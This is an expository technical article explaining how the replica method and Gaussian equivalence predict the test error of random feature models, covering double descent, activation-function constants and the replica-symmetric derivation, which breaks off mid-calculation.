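# Predicting the test error of random feature models with the replica method

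## The model, the teacher and the quantity to be predicted

A random feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which the weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Fitting the model is therefore linear regression on nonlinear functions of the input. The hidden layer can be arbitrarily wide, so the model, like many modern neural networks, can have far more adjustable weights than training examples. Theorists use it to study why networks flexible enough to memorise their training data can still predict well on new data.

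The problem is to predict the model's error on new data, without running it, from the number of training examples n, the number of features p, the input dimension d, the noise in the labels and the penalty on large weights. When n, p and d are all large, a few scalar equations determine this error. The replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, is one way to find these equations. It computes the average of a logarithm, which is hard to do directly, by averaging integer powers of the quantity inside the logarithm and then continuing the power to zero. Each integer power is treated as several copies of the system that share the same data.

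### Student, teacher and test error

An input is a vector c of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. A d × p matrix F, in the basic case also filled with independent standard Gaussians, converts it into p features:

x = σ(Fᵀc/√d)

The activation function σ acts on each component separately. Common choices are the ReLU, σ(u) = max(0, u), and the sign function. Each column of F defines one feature, and the factor 1/√d keeps the variance of σ's argument at about one for any d. The model's prediction is x·w/√p, where w is the vector of p trainable weights.

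The labels have to come from somewhere. The usual device is to fix a rule in advance, the teacher, and let it generate them; the student is the model fitted to those labels. Here the teacher is linear in the input,

y = c·θ/√d + noise of variance Δ,

and the vector θ has unit norm in the sense that ‖θ‖²/d = 1. The signal in each label then has variance one, and Δ measures the noise relative to it. The student has access to n pairs (x, y) but not to θ.

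Training is ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights. It picks the w that minimises

½ Σ (y − x·w/√p)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with the sum running over the n training examples. If X is the n × p matrix whose rows are the training features, the solution is ŵ = (XᵀX/p + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/√p. Sending λ to zero after n, p and d have gone to infinity gives the ridgeless limit.

The quantity to predict is the test error E, the mean of (y − x·ŵ/√p)² over a new input and its noisy label. A student that always predicts zero has E = 1 + Δ, and one that matched the teacher would have E = Δ, because the noise in a new label is unpredictable. In classification, the teacher outputs only the sign of c·θ/√d, the student outputs the sign of its prediction, and E is the probability that the two signs disagree.

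### Two readings of the same equations

Random feature models began as a faster approximation to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to every training input, as measured by a fixed function K(c, c′), the kernel. Kernel regression is flexible, but with n training inputs it needs training time of order n³ and memory of order n², according to *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020). In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed mapping each input through a modest number of random functions, chosen so that the inner product of two mapped inputs approximates the kernel, and then running ridge regression on the result. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, one version of their method matched the 2.2% error of an exact kernel classifier in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.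 A version with sinusoidal features had an error of 11.6% on the same dataset, so the kind of feature matters.

Some algebra shows why the shortcut works. The ridge prediction can also take the form

k·(K_p + λI)⁻¹y,

where K_p is the n × n matrix of inner products x·x′/p between training examples and k holds the same inner products between the new input and each training example. The features therefore enter only through x·x′/p, which is an average over p random functions. As p grows, that average settles on

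K(c, c′) = average over f of σ(f·c/√d) σ(f·c′/√d),

with f a fresh random column of F. This is the kernel limit: with p/n sent to infinity, the student becomes kernel regression. Users of random features want p well below n, since that is where the savings are. Theorists care at least as much about p above n.

The other reading starts from data. Photographs with thousands of pixels occupy only a small part of a space of thousands of dimensions, because most points in that space look like static. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates that the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, lie near a surface of about 14 dimensions, and the small colour images of CIFAR10, with 3,072 numbers each, near one of about 35. Their hidden manifold model imitates this structure. A short vector c gives the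 position of an example on the surface, the map σ(Fᵀc/√d) turns it into a long vector x, and the label depends only on c.

| Symbol | As random features | As a hidden manifold |
|---|---|---|
| c | the input | the position on the surface, unavailable to the student |
| F | random first-layer weights | the map from position to data |
| x | the hidden layer's output | the data, such as pixel values |
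| d | input dimension | dimension of the surface |
| p | width of the hidden layer | number of measured values per example |

The mathematics is the same in both columns, so one calculation covers both. A larger p means more neurons in the random feature reading and more pixels for the same underlying content in the hidden manifold reading. In the hidden manifold reading, F can also be a fixed matrix or one learned from data, as long as it satisfies a technical balance condition.

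### Interpolation and double descent

With λ = 0 and p below n, there are more equations than weights, so the student generally has some training error. Once p reaches n, it can fit every label exactly, including the noise. The interpolation threshold is the number of features at which this first happens, which is p = n for the squared loss. A model with p above n is overparameterised.

Test error can fall again once a model grows past that threshold, although statistics textbooks advise staying well short of it. They describe a U-shaped curve, in which error falls as a growing model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it fits more of the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted random features to 10,000 MNIST digits and found the U, then a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier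 had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. The kernel limit did better than any finite number of features. Belkin and colleagues called this shape double descent and also saw it in small trained networks and random forests.

Physicists and statisticians knew of the peak before it was called double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues on artificial data and to a 1990 calculation by Opper and colleagues, which placed the peak where the number of samples equals the number of weights. In 2000, Duin found curves much like the modern ones on real data. The older work usually kept the model fixed and varied the sample size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, distinguishes this sample-wise double descent from model-wise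 double descent, in which the model's size varies, and epoch-wise double descent, which appears during training.

### Why three sizes

Plain linear regression has a double descent of its own, and its formula is short. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and p grow together with p/n fixed and no ridge penalty. For independent inputs of unit variance, a teacher of unit norm and noise Δ, the test error tends to

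E = Δ/(1 − p/n) when p < n,

E = 1 − n/p + Δ/(1 − n/p) when p > n.

For Δ = 0.2, the error is 0.4 when there are half as many weights as samples. It grows without bound as p approaches n from either side. Past p = n there is a second descent, but the error falls only to about 0.89, near p = 1.8n, before rising towards 1.2, the error of a student that always outputs zero.

In this model, the student and the teacher each have one weight per input coordinate, so p sets the size of both. Raising p at fixed n gives the student more freedom but also more unknowns to find from the same data, so a higher error at large p does not necessarily mean that overparameterisation never helps. Hastie and colleagues can make the lowest error fall in the overparameterised region, but only by changing the problem, for instance by hiding some relevant inputs from the student or by letting the inputs lie close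 to a low-dimensional subspace. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, list the tie between parameter count and input dimension among the main defects of the linear model and use random features to remove it.

In the random feature model, d sets the number of unknowns in the teacher, n the amount of data and p the size of the student. One can therefore widen the student while holding n/d fixed, so that the task stays the same. Separating p from d also matters when n varies. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) reports that with very noisy labels the error can peak at n = p, at n = d, or at both, depending on how nonlinear the activation function is. A theory with only two sizes could not describe both peaks.

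The calculation then takes the proportional limit, in which n, p and d go to infinity while n/d and p/d stay fixed. One reason is that the teacher has d unknown coefficients, so a student can learn almost nothing about it from far fewer than d examples. When n/d and p/d are both very large, the student recovers a linear teacher completely. The informative part of the curve lies between these extremes. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) had already concluded in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* that, for simpler networks, the number of examples must scale with the number of adjustable weights for the error to drop by a finite amount.

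Mei and Montanari prove that the test error concentrates in this limit, meaning that nearly every draw of the training set, the noise and the matrix F gives almost the same value when d, n and p are large. A problem with d = 100, n = 300 and p = 600 should thus have about the same test error as one with d = 1000, n = 3000 and p = 6000, because both have n/d = 3 and p/d = 6.

When n and p grow only in proportion to d, a random feature model can learn at most the linear part of any target. Mei and Montanari allow the target a nonlinear part, which counts as additional noise. Assuming a linear teacher is therefore less restrictive than it looks, though the proportional scaling does limit what the model can learn.

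### Typical cases and worst cases

The best-known results of learning theory in computer science bound the error through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension D, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If the class contains the true rule, the error is at most of order D/n, up to logarithms. This bound holds for every distribution of inputs and every rule in the class, but it gives no information when n is smaller than D. For a student with p weights, D is roughly p, so this is the region where the second descent occurs. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, pointed to experiments on handwritten characters in which networks generalised well from fewer examples than they had weights.

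A typical-case analysis fixes the distribution of the inputs and the teacher and computes the error that results from almost every dataset of that kind. It gives the error curve itself, including constants and peaks, whereas a worst-case analysis gives an upper bound. The curve holds only for the assumed distribution, however, and the traditional assumption of independent Gaussian inputs describes images and text poorly. The hidden manifold interpretation partly addresses this problem. The data x are correlated and non-Gaussian, but the underlying coordinates c are still Gaussian.

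### Where the approach came from

Physicists first studied neural networks as models of memory. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of N neurons that could store about 0.14N random patterns and closely resembled existing models of disordered magnets. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida then asked how many patterns any choice of weights could store. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes how they measured the volume of weight vectors that reproduce every pattern and used the replica method to compute its typical size. For continuous weights, this volume shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight.

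Replacing the random labels with those of a teacher turns the problem into learning a rule. Goldt and colleagues credit this set-up to Gardner and Derrida as well, and *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) used replicas to study a single-layer network trained on noisy examples from a reference network. Biehl's *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (2021) shows why such calculations are possible with an example in which teacher and student are both perceptrons, which output the sign of a weighted sum of N inputs. For a random input, the two weighted sums are correlated Gaussian variables with correlation R = w·w*/N, where w and w* are the two weight vectors. The probability that the signs disagree is then arccos(R)/π. This probability depends on the weights only through R, the overlap between student and teacher, so the theory only has to find the typical value of R. The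 random feature model needs a few overlaps instead of one.

For a long time these methods covered networks with a handful of hidden units. Around 2019, two approaches began to cover the case where the hidden layer is as large as the input. Mei and Montanari used random matrix theory to express the test error of ridge regression through the log-determinant of a large random matrix built from the features, and proved a formula for its limit. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, started from the hidden manifold and used replicas. Their formula covers any convex loss, including those used for classification, and a wide range of matrices F, but they conjecture rather than prove that it is exact. For ridge regression with a Gaussian F, it reproduces Mei and Montanari's theorem. Both approaches rely on Gaussian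 equivalence, which replaces the nonlinear features with linear ones plus independent noise.

Comparing numbers between the two papers requires accounting for their different conventions. Mei and Montanari write N for p and draw their inputs from a sphere of radius √d, which makes no difference in the limit. Their test error leaves out the label noise, so Δ must be added to it to get E. They also divide the squared loss by n and scale the penalty differently, so their λ must be multiplied by n/d to get the λ used here. In classification, Gerace and colleagues multiply the squared error by ¼ to turn it into an error rate, because two different labels of ±1 have a squared difference of 4.

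## First step: replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones

The activation function is what makes the test error hard to compute. If σ were linear, the features would be Gaussian and the student would be an ordinary linear regression on correlated inputs. With a nonlinear σ, the p features of an example are non-Gaussian and depend on one another, since all of them come from the same d random numbers. Gaussian equivalence gets round this by replacing the feature vector x = σ(Fᵀc/√d) with

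x_G = κ0·1 + κ1·Fᵀc/√d + κ*·z.

Here 1 is a vector of p ones, and z is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian entries, drawn anew for each example and independent of c. The labels do not change. The claim is that the training and test errors have the same limits with x_G as with x when n, p and d grow in proportion.

### Three constants for each activation function

Let g be a standard Gaussian number and let angle brackets denote averages. Then

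κ0 = ⟨σ(g)⟩, κ1 = ⟨g σ(g)⟩, κ*² = ⟨σ(g)²⟩ − κ0² − κ1².

The straight line κ0 + κ1g is the best linear approximation to σ(g) in mean squared error, and κ*² is the error that remains. A finer split uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2, He₃(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6.

The normalized Hermite polynomials He_k are uncorrelated with one another and have mean square one under a standard Gaussian input g. Any reasonable activation function can be written as σ(u) = μ₀He₀(u) + μ₁He₁(u) + μ₂He₂(u) + …, with coefficients μ_k = ⟨σ(g)He_k(g)⟩. So κ0 = μ₀, κ1 = μ₁, and κ*² = μ₂² + μ₃² + … is the part of the mean square of σ(g) that comes from terms of degree two and above.

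For the sign function, σ² is always 1 and κ1 is the average of |g|, which is √(2/π). For the ReLU, ⟨gσ(g)⟩ and ⟨σ(g)²⟩ both equal ⟨g²⟩/2 = 1/2. For erf, ⟨σ(g)²⟩ = (2/π)·arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465.

| Activation | κ0 | κ1 | κ*² | κ* | b = κ*²/κ1² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363 | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| erf | 0 | 2/√(3π) ≈ 0.651 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| ReLU | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 | 1/2 | 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 | 0.301 | 0.363 |

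Multiplying σ by a constant scales κ1 and κ* by the same factor and does not change b. Measured by b, erf is nearly linear and sign is the most nonlinear of the three. An even function such as u² − 1 has κ1 = 0, so a student with such features learns nothing about a linear teacher in the proportional limit.

### Why the covariances match

Take a fixed weight vector w and a new input. Write ŷ = x·w/√p for the student's output and ν = c·θ/√d for the teacher's output before noise. The test error is then

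E = 1 + Δ − 2⟨νŷ⟩ + ⟨ŷ²⟩,

so only two averages are needed, and both follow from the covariances of the features with one another and with the teacher.

Let f_i be the i-th column of F. The argument of feature i is u_i = f_i·c/√d, which is close to a standard Gaussian, and the arguments of features i and j have correlation r_ij = f_i·f_j/d. For two standard Gaussians with correlation r, the average of He_k(u_i)He_l(u_j) is r^k when k = l and zero otherwise. The covariance between features i and j is therefore

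κ1² r_ij + μ₂² r_ij² + μ₃² r_ij³ + ….

On the diagonal, r = 1 and the sum is κ1² + κ*². Off the diagonal, two random columns have a correlation r of order 1/√d, so the linear term is of order 1/√d, the quadratic term 1/d and the cubic term 1/d^(3/2).

A small entry can still matter, because there are about p² of them. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix decides the question. A symmetric p × p matrix of random entries of size ε has eigenvalues up to about 2ε√p. With ε = 1/√d this is 2√(p/d), which stays of order one in the proportional limit, so the linear term survives. The quadratic entries fluctuate by only √2/d around their mean, which gives 2√2·√p/d, and this shrinks like 1/√d. Their mean, 1/d in every entry, amounts to a small random shift common to all features, and one can absorb it into the constant term. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail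 and how to fix it*, carry out this argument for every degree. From degree two upwards only the diagonal remains, and the covariance becomes

κ1²·FᵀF/d + κ*²·I,

which is exactly the covariance of x_G.

The speed of convergence to the limit depends on the activation function. For d = 1000 and p = 6000, the quadratic term perturbs the identity matrix by a matrix with eigenvalues up to about 0.22. For ReLU, this term contributes 0.080 of the 0.091 in κ*². Odd functions such as sign and erf have no quadratic term, so their corrections start at the cubic term and shrink faster, like 1/d.

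Now the two averages follow. Define v = Fw/√p, a vector with d components that acts as the student's effective linear rule. When κ0 = 0,

⟨νŷ⟩ = κ1 m, with m = v·θ/d,

⟨ŷ²⟩ = κ1² q_s + κ*² q_w, with q_s = ‖v‖²/d and q_w = ‖w‖²/p.

Substituting them and collecting terms gives

E = Δ + ‖θ − κ1v‖²/d + κ*² q_w.

The first term is the noise in the new label. The second is the gap between the student's linear rule and the teacher. The third is noise from the nonlinear part of the student's features, and it grows with the size of the weights. So even if the student has thousands of weights, its test error depends on them only through the three overlaps m, q_s and q_w.

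A nonzero κ0, as in the ReLU, adds (κ0·Σw_i/√p)² to the error. The student can remove this term by keeping the sum of its weights near zero, which is one constraint on p weights. For simplicity, Gerace and colleagues restrict their formulas to activation functions with κ0 = 0.

### Why the nonlinear part looks like noise

It may seem odd that a deterministic function of c can pass for independent noise. The kernel explains why. By the same expansion, with inputs and columns of F exchanged, the similarity between two inputs in the kernel limit is

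K(c, c′) = κ0² + κ1² (c·c′/d) + μ₂² (c·c′/d)² + ….

For two different training inputs, c·c′/d is of order 1/√d, so the quadratic part contributes only order 1/d to their similarity, but it contributes order one to the similarity of an input with itself. The student can therefore use the nonlinear part to fit the label of one training example, including its noise, with almost no effect on its prediction for any other input. In the kernel matrix of the training set, the nonlinear part reduces to κ*² on the diagonal, just as ridge regression adds λ there. This is the source of self-induced regularisation.

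Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A linear function of c has d coefficients, and a quadratic one has d(d+1)/2 more. For d = 200, these counts are 200 and 20,100. With 600 examples, a student can estimate the linear coefficients fairly well but cannot estimate the quadratic ones. When n and p grow like d², the student can start to estimate the quadratic coefficients, and the simple replacement fails.

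### Balance conditions

For regression with a given w, the covariances are enough to compute the test error, but for classification they are not. Only if ŷ and ν are jointly Gaussian can we use the formula arccos(R)/π for the probability that student and teacher disagree, where R = κ1m/√(κ1²q_s + κ*²q_w). The training loss also depends on more than the covariances unless it is quadratic.

The student's output is a sum of p terms, w_iσ(u_i)/√p, so a central limit theorem should make it Gaussian, as long as the terms depend only weakly on one another and no small group of them dominates. Gerace and colleagues state this as two balance conditions for odd σ. The first is that, for any two different columns of F,

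(1/√d) Σ_ρ F_ρi F_ρj = O(1),

where ρ runs over the d input coordinates and O(1) means that the quantity stays bounded as d and p grow. Independent Gaussian columns satisfy it. Two identical columns violate it, since their nonlinear parts are then the same number instead of two independent ones.

The second condition concerns the weights:

(1/√p) Σ_i (w_i)^k F_ρ₁i F_ρ₂i ⋯ F_ρqi = O(1),

for every k ≥ 0 and every choice of one or more distinct coordinates ρ₁, …, ρq. With several students, a product of k weights, one from each chosen student, replaces the power. Suppose that w₁ = √p and all other weights are zero. The student's output is then σ(u₁), which for sign features is always +1 or −1 and could hardly be less Gaussian. The condition duly fails at k = 2, where the sum grows like √p.

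Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) make the fixed-weight statement rigorous in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*. Their Gaussian equivalence theorem bounds the distance between the true joint distribution of the outputs and a Gaussian one in terms of the student's weights and the correlations between the columns of F. It assumes columns of equal norm, bounded weights and a smooth σ. A σ of bounded slope, such as the ReLU, also works, but convergence is slower.

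### Weights that depend on the data

Training breaks the main assumption of these arguments, that w is fixed before the inputs are drawn. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that in high dimension the trained model's outputs ŷ on the training set need not be nearly Gaussian, even when the features are exactly Gaussian. Each training example pulls the weights ŵ towards fitting its own label, which distorts the distribution of these outputs. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, plotted the outputs for tanh features and the logistic loss, with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1800. The histograms deviate visibly from Gaussian curves, and the deviation grows as the ridge penalty shrinks. If the equivalence holds after training, the distortion has to be the same in both models.

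The problem is milder in the replica computation. The weights of the copies are random but concentrate on vectors with a low training objective. The computation averages over the data while holding the weights of all copies fixed, which is the situation the theorem covers. The remaining assumption is that the weights that dominate the calculation satisfy the balance conditions. Gerace and colleagues assume this stronger version, which they call replicated Gaussian equivalence, without proving it.

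They tested the replacement with sign features, the logistic loss, λ = 10⁻³, d = 200 and n/d = 3, training students on both the original features and the Gaussian ones. The training loss and test error of the two models agree with each other and with the replica formula. The test is demanding because sign is strongly nonlinear and discontinuous, and formulas for ridge regression don't cover the logistic loss. But simulations can't rule out exceptions in other settings.

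### From random matrices to a universality theorem

The idea predates its use in learning theory. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) traces it to El Karoui, who showed in 2010 that for Gaussian data the eigenvalues of a large kernel matrix are, in the limit, a linear function of the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Pennington and Worah extended this to random features in 2017, and Mei and Montanari built their exact formula for ridge regression on it. Such results are very useful for ridge regression because the solution is explicit and the error reduces to traces of matrices built from the features. With the logistic loss there is no explicit solution, and the eigenvalues do not determine the error.

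By 2020 several groups were using the equivalence as a conjecture. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the student's and teacher's outputs on new inputs stay jointly Gaussian after training, and supported this with simulations on images from pre-trained generative networks. *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020) stated a "uniform" version of the conjecture, strong enough to transfer the whole analysis of training to the Gaussian model.

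Hu and Lu then proved the equivalence for a broad class of losses. Their method starts with nonlinear features for all n training examples and replaces them with Gaussian ones, one example at a time. There are about as many swaps as weights, so each swap must change the training objective, divided by p, by far less than 1/p on average for the total change to be negligible.

1. Remove example k and train on the other n − 1. The resulting weights are independent of example k in either version.
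2. Put example k back. To good accuracy, the increase in the training objective depends only on the label, the output that the leave-one-out weights give for example k, and one further scalar that is almost the same for both versions.
3. Because those weights never met example k, the central limit theorem for fixed weights applies. The output and the teacher's signal have nearly the same joint distribution in both versions, and so does the increase in the objective.

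The error of the central limit theorem grows with the largest single weight, so Hu and Lu also have to show that no trained weight becomes large. This is the balance requirement again, but here they prove it for the trained weights instead of assuming it. Each swap then adds an error of at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithms, and all n swaps together add at most about 1/√p.

The swapping argument shows that both models have the same training error in the limit. To extend this to the test error, Hu and Lu add a small multiple τ of ⟨ŷ²⟩ to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ at τ = 0 equals ⟨ŷ²⟩ for the trained student. The swapping argument also applies to the modified objective, so both models have the same ⟨ŷ²⟩ in the limit. The same method works for ⟨νŷ⟩, the other average in the test error.

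The theorem requires a loss that is convex and smooth in the prediction. The squared and logistic losses qualify, but the hinge loss of support vector machines does not, although Hu and Lu sketch an extension by smoothing. The penalty must be strongly convex, so λ must be positive. F must have independent Gaussian entries, and σ must be an odd function with bounded first, second and third derivatives, such as tanh or erf. Sign is not smooth, and the ReLU is neither smooth nor odd, so the theorem covers neither the d = 200 test nor many practical networks. Hu and Lu regard the restriction to odd functions as a limitation of their proof. Their simulations support this view, since ReLU features with d = 200 and n = 600 gave nearly the same training and test errors as the Gaussian model.

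Later work relaxed several of these assumptions. Saeed and Montanari dropped the requirement that the objective be strongly convex. Instead of swapping examples, they move all of them at once along a continuous path from the original features to the Gaussian ones and bound how much the minimum changes along the way. Their result covers random features and the linearised networks of neural tangent theory, though the test error requires further conditions. The minimiser must be a weight vector whose outputs are nearly Gaussian, because otherwise the two minima can differ. For example, suppose the features are independent ±1 variables, the weight vector has length one, and the loss is zero when the output is +1 or −1. Putting all the weight on one feature then gives zero loss on every example. With Gaussian features and enough examples per weight, no weight vector of length one brings the loss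 close to zero.

*Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) extends the equivalence to several random layers, and Montanari, Saeed and two co-authors extended it to maximum-margin classifiers. Wen and colleagues showed that it can fail when n and p grow like d² and the teacher depends on a few directions of the input. In that setting, the Gaussian model gives the right errors if the training and test losses are both squared, but fails if either is not.

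## Second step: carry out the replica computation

The replica computation finds the values that the three overlaps m, q_s and q_w take after training. From here on m is written m_s. It starts from the training objective

H(w) = Σ ℓ(y, x·w/√p) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n examples and ℓ can be any convex loss. Ridge regression has ℓ(y, ŷ) = ½(y − ŷ)². The steps below follow the appendices of Gerace and colleagues and assume κ0 = 0, so that features have mean zero. Four of them have no proof in this derivation. The text flags each one as unproved where it occurs, and the reasons for trusting them come at the end.

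### From a minimum to an integral

For a general loss no formula gives the trained weights ŵ, so there is nothing explicit to average over datasets. An integral is easier to handle. Define a probability density over weight vectors,

P(w) = e^(−βH(w))/Z, with Z = ∫ e^(−βH(w)) dw.

Physicists call P a Gibbs measure, Z its partition function and 1/β the temperature. Weights with a lower training objective are more probable, and P concentrates more on them as β grows. With a convex loss and λ > 0, the objective has a single minimiser ŵ, so all the probability concentrates at ŵ as β → ∞. In the same limit, −log Z/(βp) tends to H(ŵ)/p. For a loss of bounded curvature, such as the squared or logistic loss, these two quantities differ by at most order (log β)/β however large p is, so β can go to infinity at the end of the computation.

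The calculation expresses log Z as the stationary value of a function of the overlaps, and the stationary point gives their typical values.

### Why r copies appear

Each dataset has its own Z, but in the proportional limit log Z/p is self-averaging, which means that almost every dataset gives the same value. We therefore only need the average of log Z. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses the same property for the same kind of student.

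Averaging Z itself would be much simpler, since Z is an integral of a product over examples, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that log Z is Gaussian with mean pa and variance ps². Then

(1/p) log⟨Z⟩ = a + s²/2,

although almost every dataset has log Z/p close to a. With p = 1000 and s = 1, the datasets that dominate ⟨Z⟩ have a log Z about 1000 above its mean, or 32 standard deviations. Nobody would ever meet one of them.

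Taking a power r of Z before averaging changes the result to

(1/(rp)) log⟨Z^r⟩ = a + rs²/2,

and the unwanted term vanishes as r → 0. This works for any distribution of Z, because Z^r = 1 + r log Z + … for small r, and hence

⟨log Z⟩ = lim (r → 0) of (1/r) log⟨Z^r⟩.

When r is a positive integer, Z^r is the partition function of r students with weights w¹, …, wʳ, all fitted to the same data. We compute ⟨Z^r⟩ for these integers, find an expression in which r can be any number, and let r go to zero. This continuation in r is unproved.

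### Average over the data

Write ŷ_a = x·w^a/√p for the output of copy a on an example. Then

Z^r = ∫ dw¹…dwʳ exp(−(βλ/2) Σ_a ‖w^a‖²) × Π over examples of exp(−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ŷ_a)).

For a given dataset the copies are independent of one another. Now hold all the weights fixed and average over the data first. The examples are independent, so the average of the product is the n-th power of the average for a single example,

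⟨exp(−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ŷ_a))⟩.

Inside this bracket, every copy receives the same input and label, so averaging over the data makes the copies depend on one another. Much of the remaining work is separating them again.

A single example enters only through r + 1 numbers: the teacher's signal ν = c·θ/√d, from which the label comes, and the outputs ŷ_1, …, ŷ_r. Gaussian equivalence makes these jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances

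⟨ν²⟩ = 1,

⟨νŷ_a⟩ = κ1 m_s^a,

⟨ŷ_a ŷ_b⟩ = κ1² q_s^ab + κ*² q_w^ab,

where

v^a = Fw^a/√p, m_s^a = v^a·θ/d, q_s^ab = v^a·v^b/d, q_w^ab = w^a·w^b/p.

The computation now involves overlaps between different copies, as well as the overlaps of each copy with itself and with the teacher. This step requires the balance conditions to hold for weights drawn from the Gibbs measure, which is the replicated Gaussian equivalence of the previous section and is not proved here. Gerace and colleagues show that, once the outputs are Gaussian, the model has the same ⟨Z^r⟩ as one whose features are linear with added Gaussian noise, so the rest of the computation is the same for both.

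### Trade the weights for overlaps

The data average now depends on the rp weights only through the overlaps. With three copies there are 15 of them: three m_s^a, six q_s^ab and six q_w^ab. To integrate over overlaps instead of weights, insert for each one a delta function that fixes its value, for example

1 = p ∫ dq_w^ab δ(p q_w^ab − w^a·w^b),

and write the delta function as an integral of an exponential,

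δ(u) = ∫ (dq̂/2πi) e^(−q̂u),

with q̂ running along the imaginary axis. Each overlap thereby acquires a conjugate variable, marked by a hat. The weights now appear only in exponentials of scalar products, and

⟨Z^r⟩ ∝ ∫ e^(pΦ) d(overlaps) d(conjugates),

Φ = −(d/p) Σ_a m_s^a m̂_s^a − Σ_(a≤b) [(d/p) q_s^ab q̂_s^ab + q_w^ab q̂_w^ab] + (n/p)Ψ_y + Ψ_w.

The data and the loss sit in one function and the weights and F in the other:

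Ψ_y = log ⟨exp(−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ŷ_a))⟩,

Ψ_w = (1/p) log ∫ dw¹…dwʳ exp( −(βλ/2) Σ_a ‖w^a‖² + Σ_(a≤b) [q̂_w^ab w^a·w^b + q̂_s^ab v^a·v^b] + Σ_a m̂_s^a v^a·θ ).

Gerace and colleagues treat the teacher's squared norm ρ = ‖θ‖²/d as another overlap. Because ⟨Z⁰⟩ must equal 1, the conjugate of ρ vanishes and ρ keeps its given value, which is one here.

The exponent is proportional to p and the number of integration variables does not grow with p, so as p → ∞ the point where Φ is stationary in all its arguments dominates the integral. By the saddle-point method, (1/p) log⟨Z^r⟩ tends to the value of Φ at that point. This calculation takes p → ∞ first, at integer r, whereas the original recipe takes r → 0 at finite p and then p → ∞. The exchange of the two limits is unproved.

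### Treat all copies alike

The stationary point is a set of r × r matrices, and it is not obvious what a matrix with r rows means when r is a third, or zero. One needs a form for these matrices with a fixed number of parameters, in which r appears only as an ordinary number. The replica-symmetric ansatz is the simplest choice. It assumes that all copies have the same relation to the teacher and that all pairs of copies have the same relation to each other:

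m_s^a = m_s for every copy,

q_s^ab = q_s and q_w^ab = q_w for every pair of different copies,

q_s^aa = q_s + V_s and q_w^aa = q_w + V_w for every copy with itself.

The conjugates are m̂_s for every copy, q̂_s and q̂_w for each pair of distinct copies, and −½(V̂_s − q̂_s) and −½(V̂_w − q̂_w) on the diagonal. Five overlaps and five conjugates then describe any number of copies. The ansatz is unproved at this stage, but convexity is a good argument for it.

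V_s and V_w measure how much more a copy overlaps with itself than with another copy, so they are the variances of v and w under the Gibbs measure for one dataset.

### Separate the copies and let r go to zero

With the symmetric form, the outputs of the copies have covariance Q + V on the diagonal and Q off it, where

Q = κ1² q_s + κ*² q_w, V = κ1² V_s + κ*² V_w, M = κ1 m_s.

Gaussian variables with this covariance have a simple representation,

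ŷ_a = ω + √V ε_a.

The number ω is Gaussian with variance Q, has covariance M with the teacher's signal ν, and is common to all copies. The ε_a are independent standard Gaussians, one per copy. Once ω and y are given, the copies are independent, and the average over r copies becomes an r-th power:

Ψ_y = log ⟨ζ_y(y, ω)^r⟩, with ζ_y(y, ω) = average over ε of exp(−βℓ(y, ω + √V ε)).

The outer average is over ω, ν and the label y. As r → 0, Ψ_y/r tends to ⟨log ζ_y(y, ω)⟩. Gerace and colleagues reach the same expression by inverting the covariance matrix and applying the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation, which rewrites the exponential of a square as a Gaussian average of exponentials of a linear term.

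That transformation is the quickest route for the weights. In the exponent of Ψ_w, the terms in v combine to

−½V̂_s Σ_a ‖v^a‖² + ½q̂_s ‖Σ_a v^a‖²,

and only the last term couples the copies. For a vector ξ of d independent standard Gaussians,

exp(½q̂_s ‖Σ_a v^a‖²) = ⟨exp(√q̂_s ξ·Σ_a v^a)⟩,

which is a product over copies inside an average. The terms in w need a second vector ζ, with p entries. As r → 0, Ψ_w/r then tends to (1/p)⟨log I⟩, where

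I = ∫ dw exp( −½(βλ + V̂_w)‖w‖² − ½V̂_s‖v‖² + (m̂_s θ + √q̂_s ξ)·v + √q̂_w ζ·w ).

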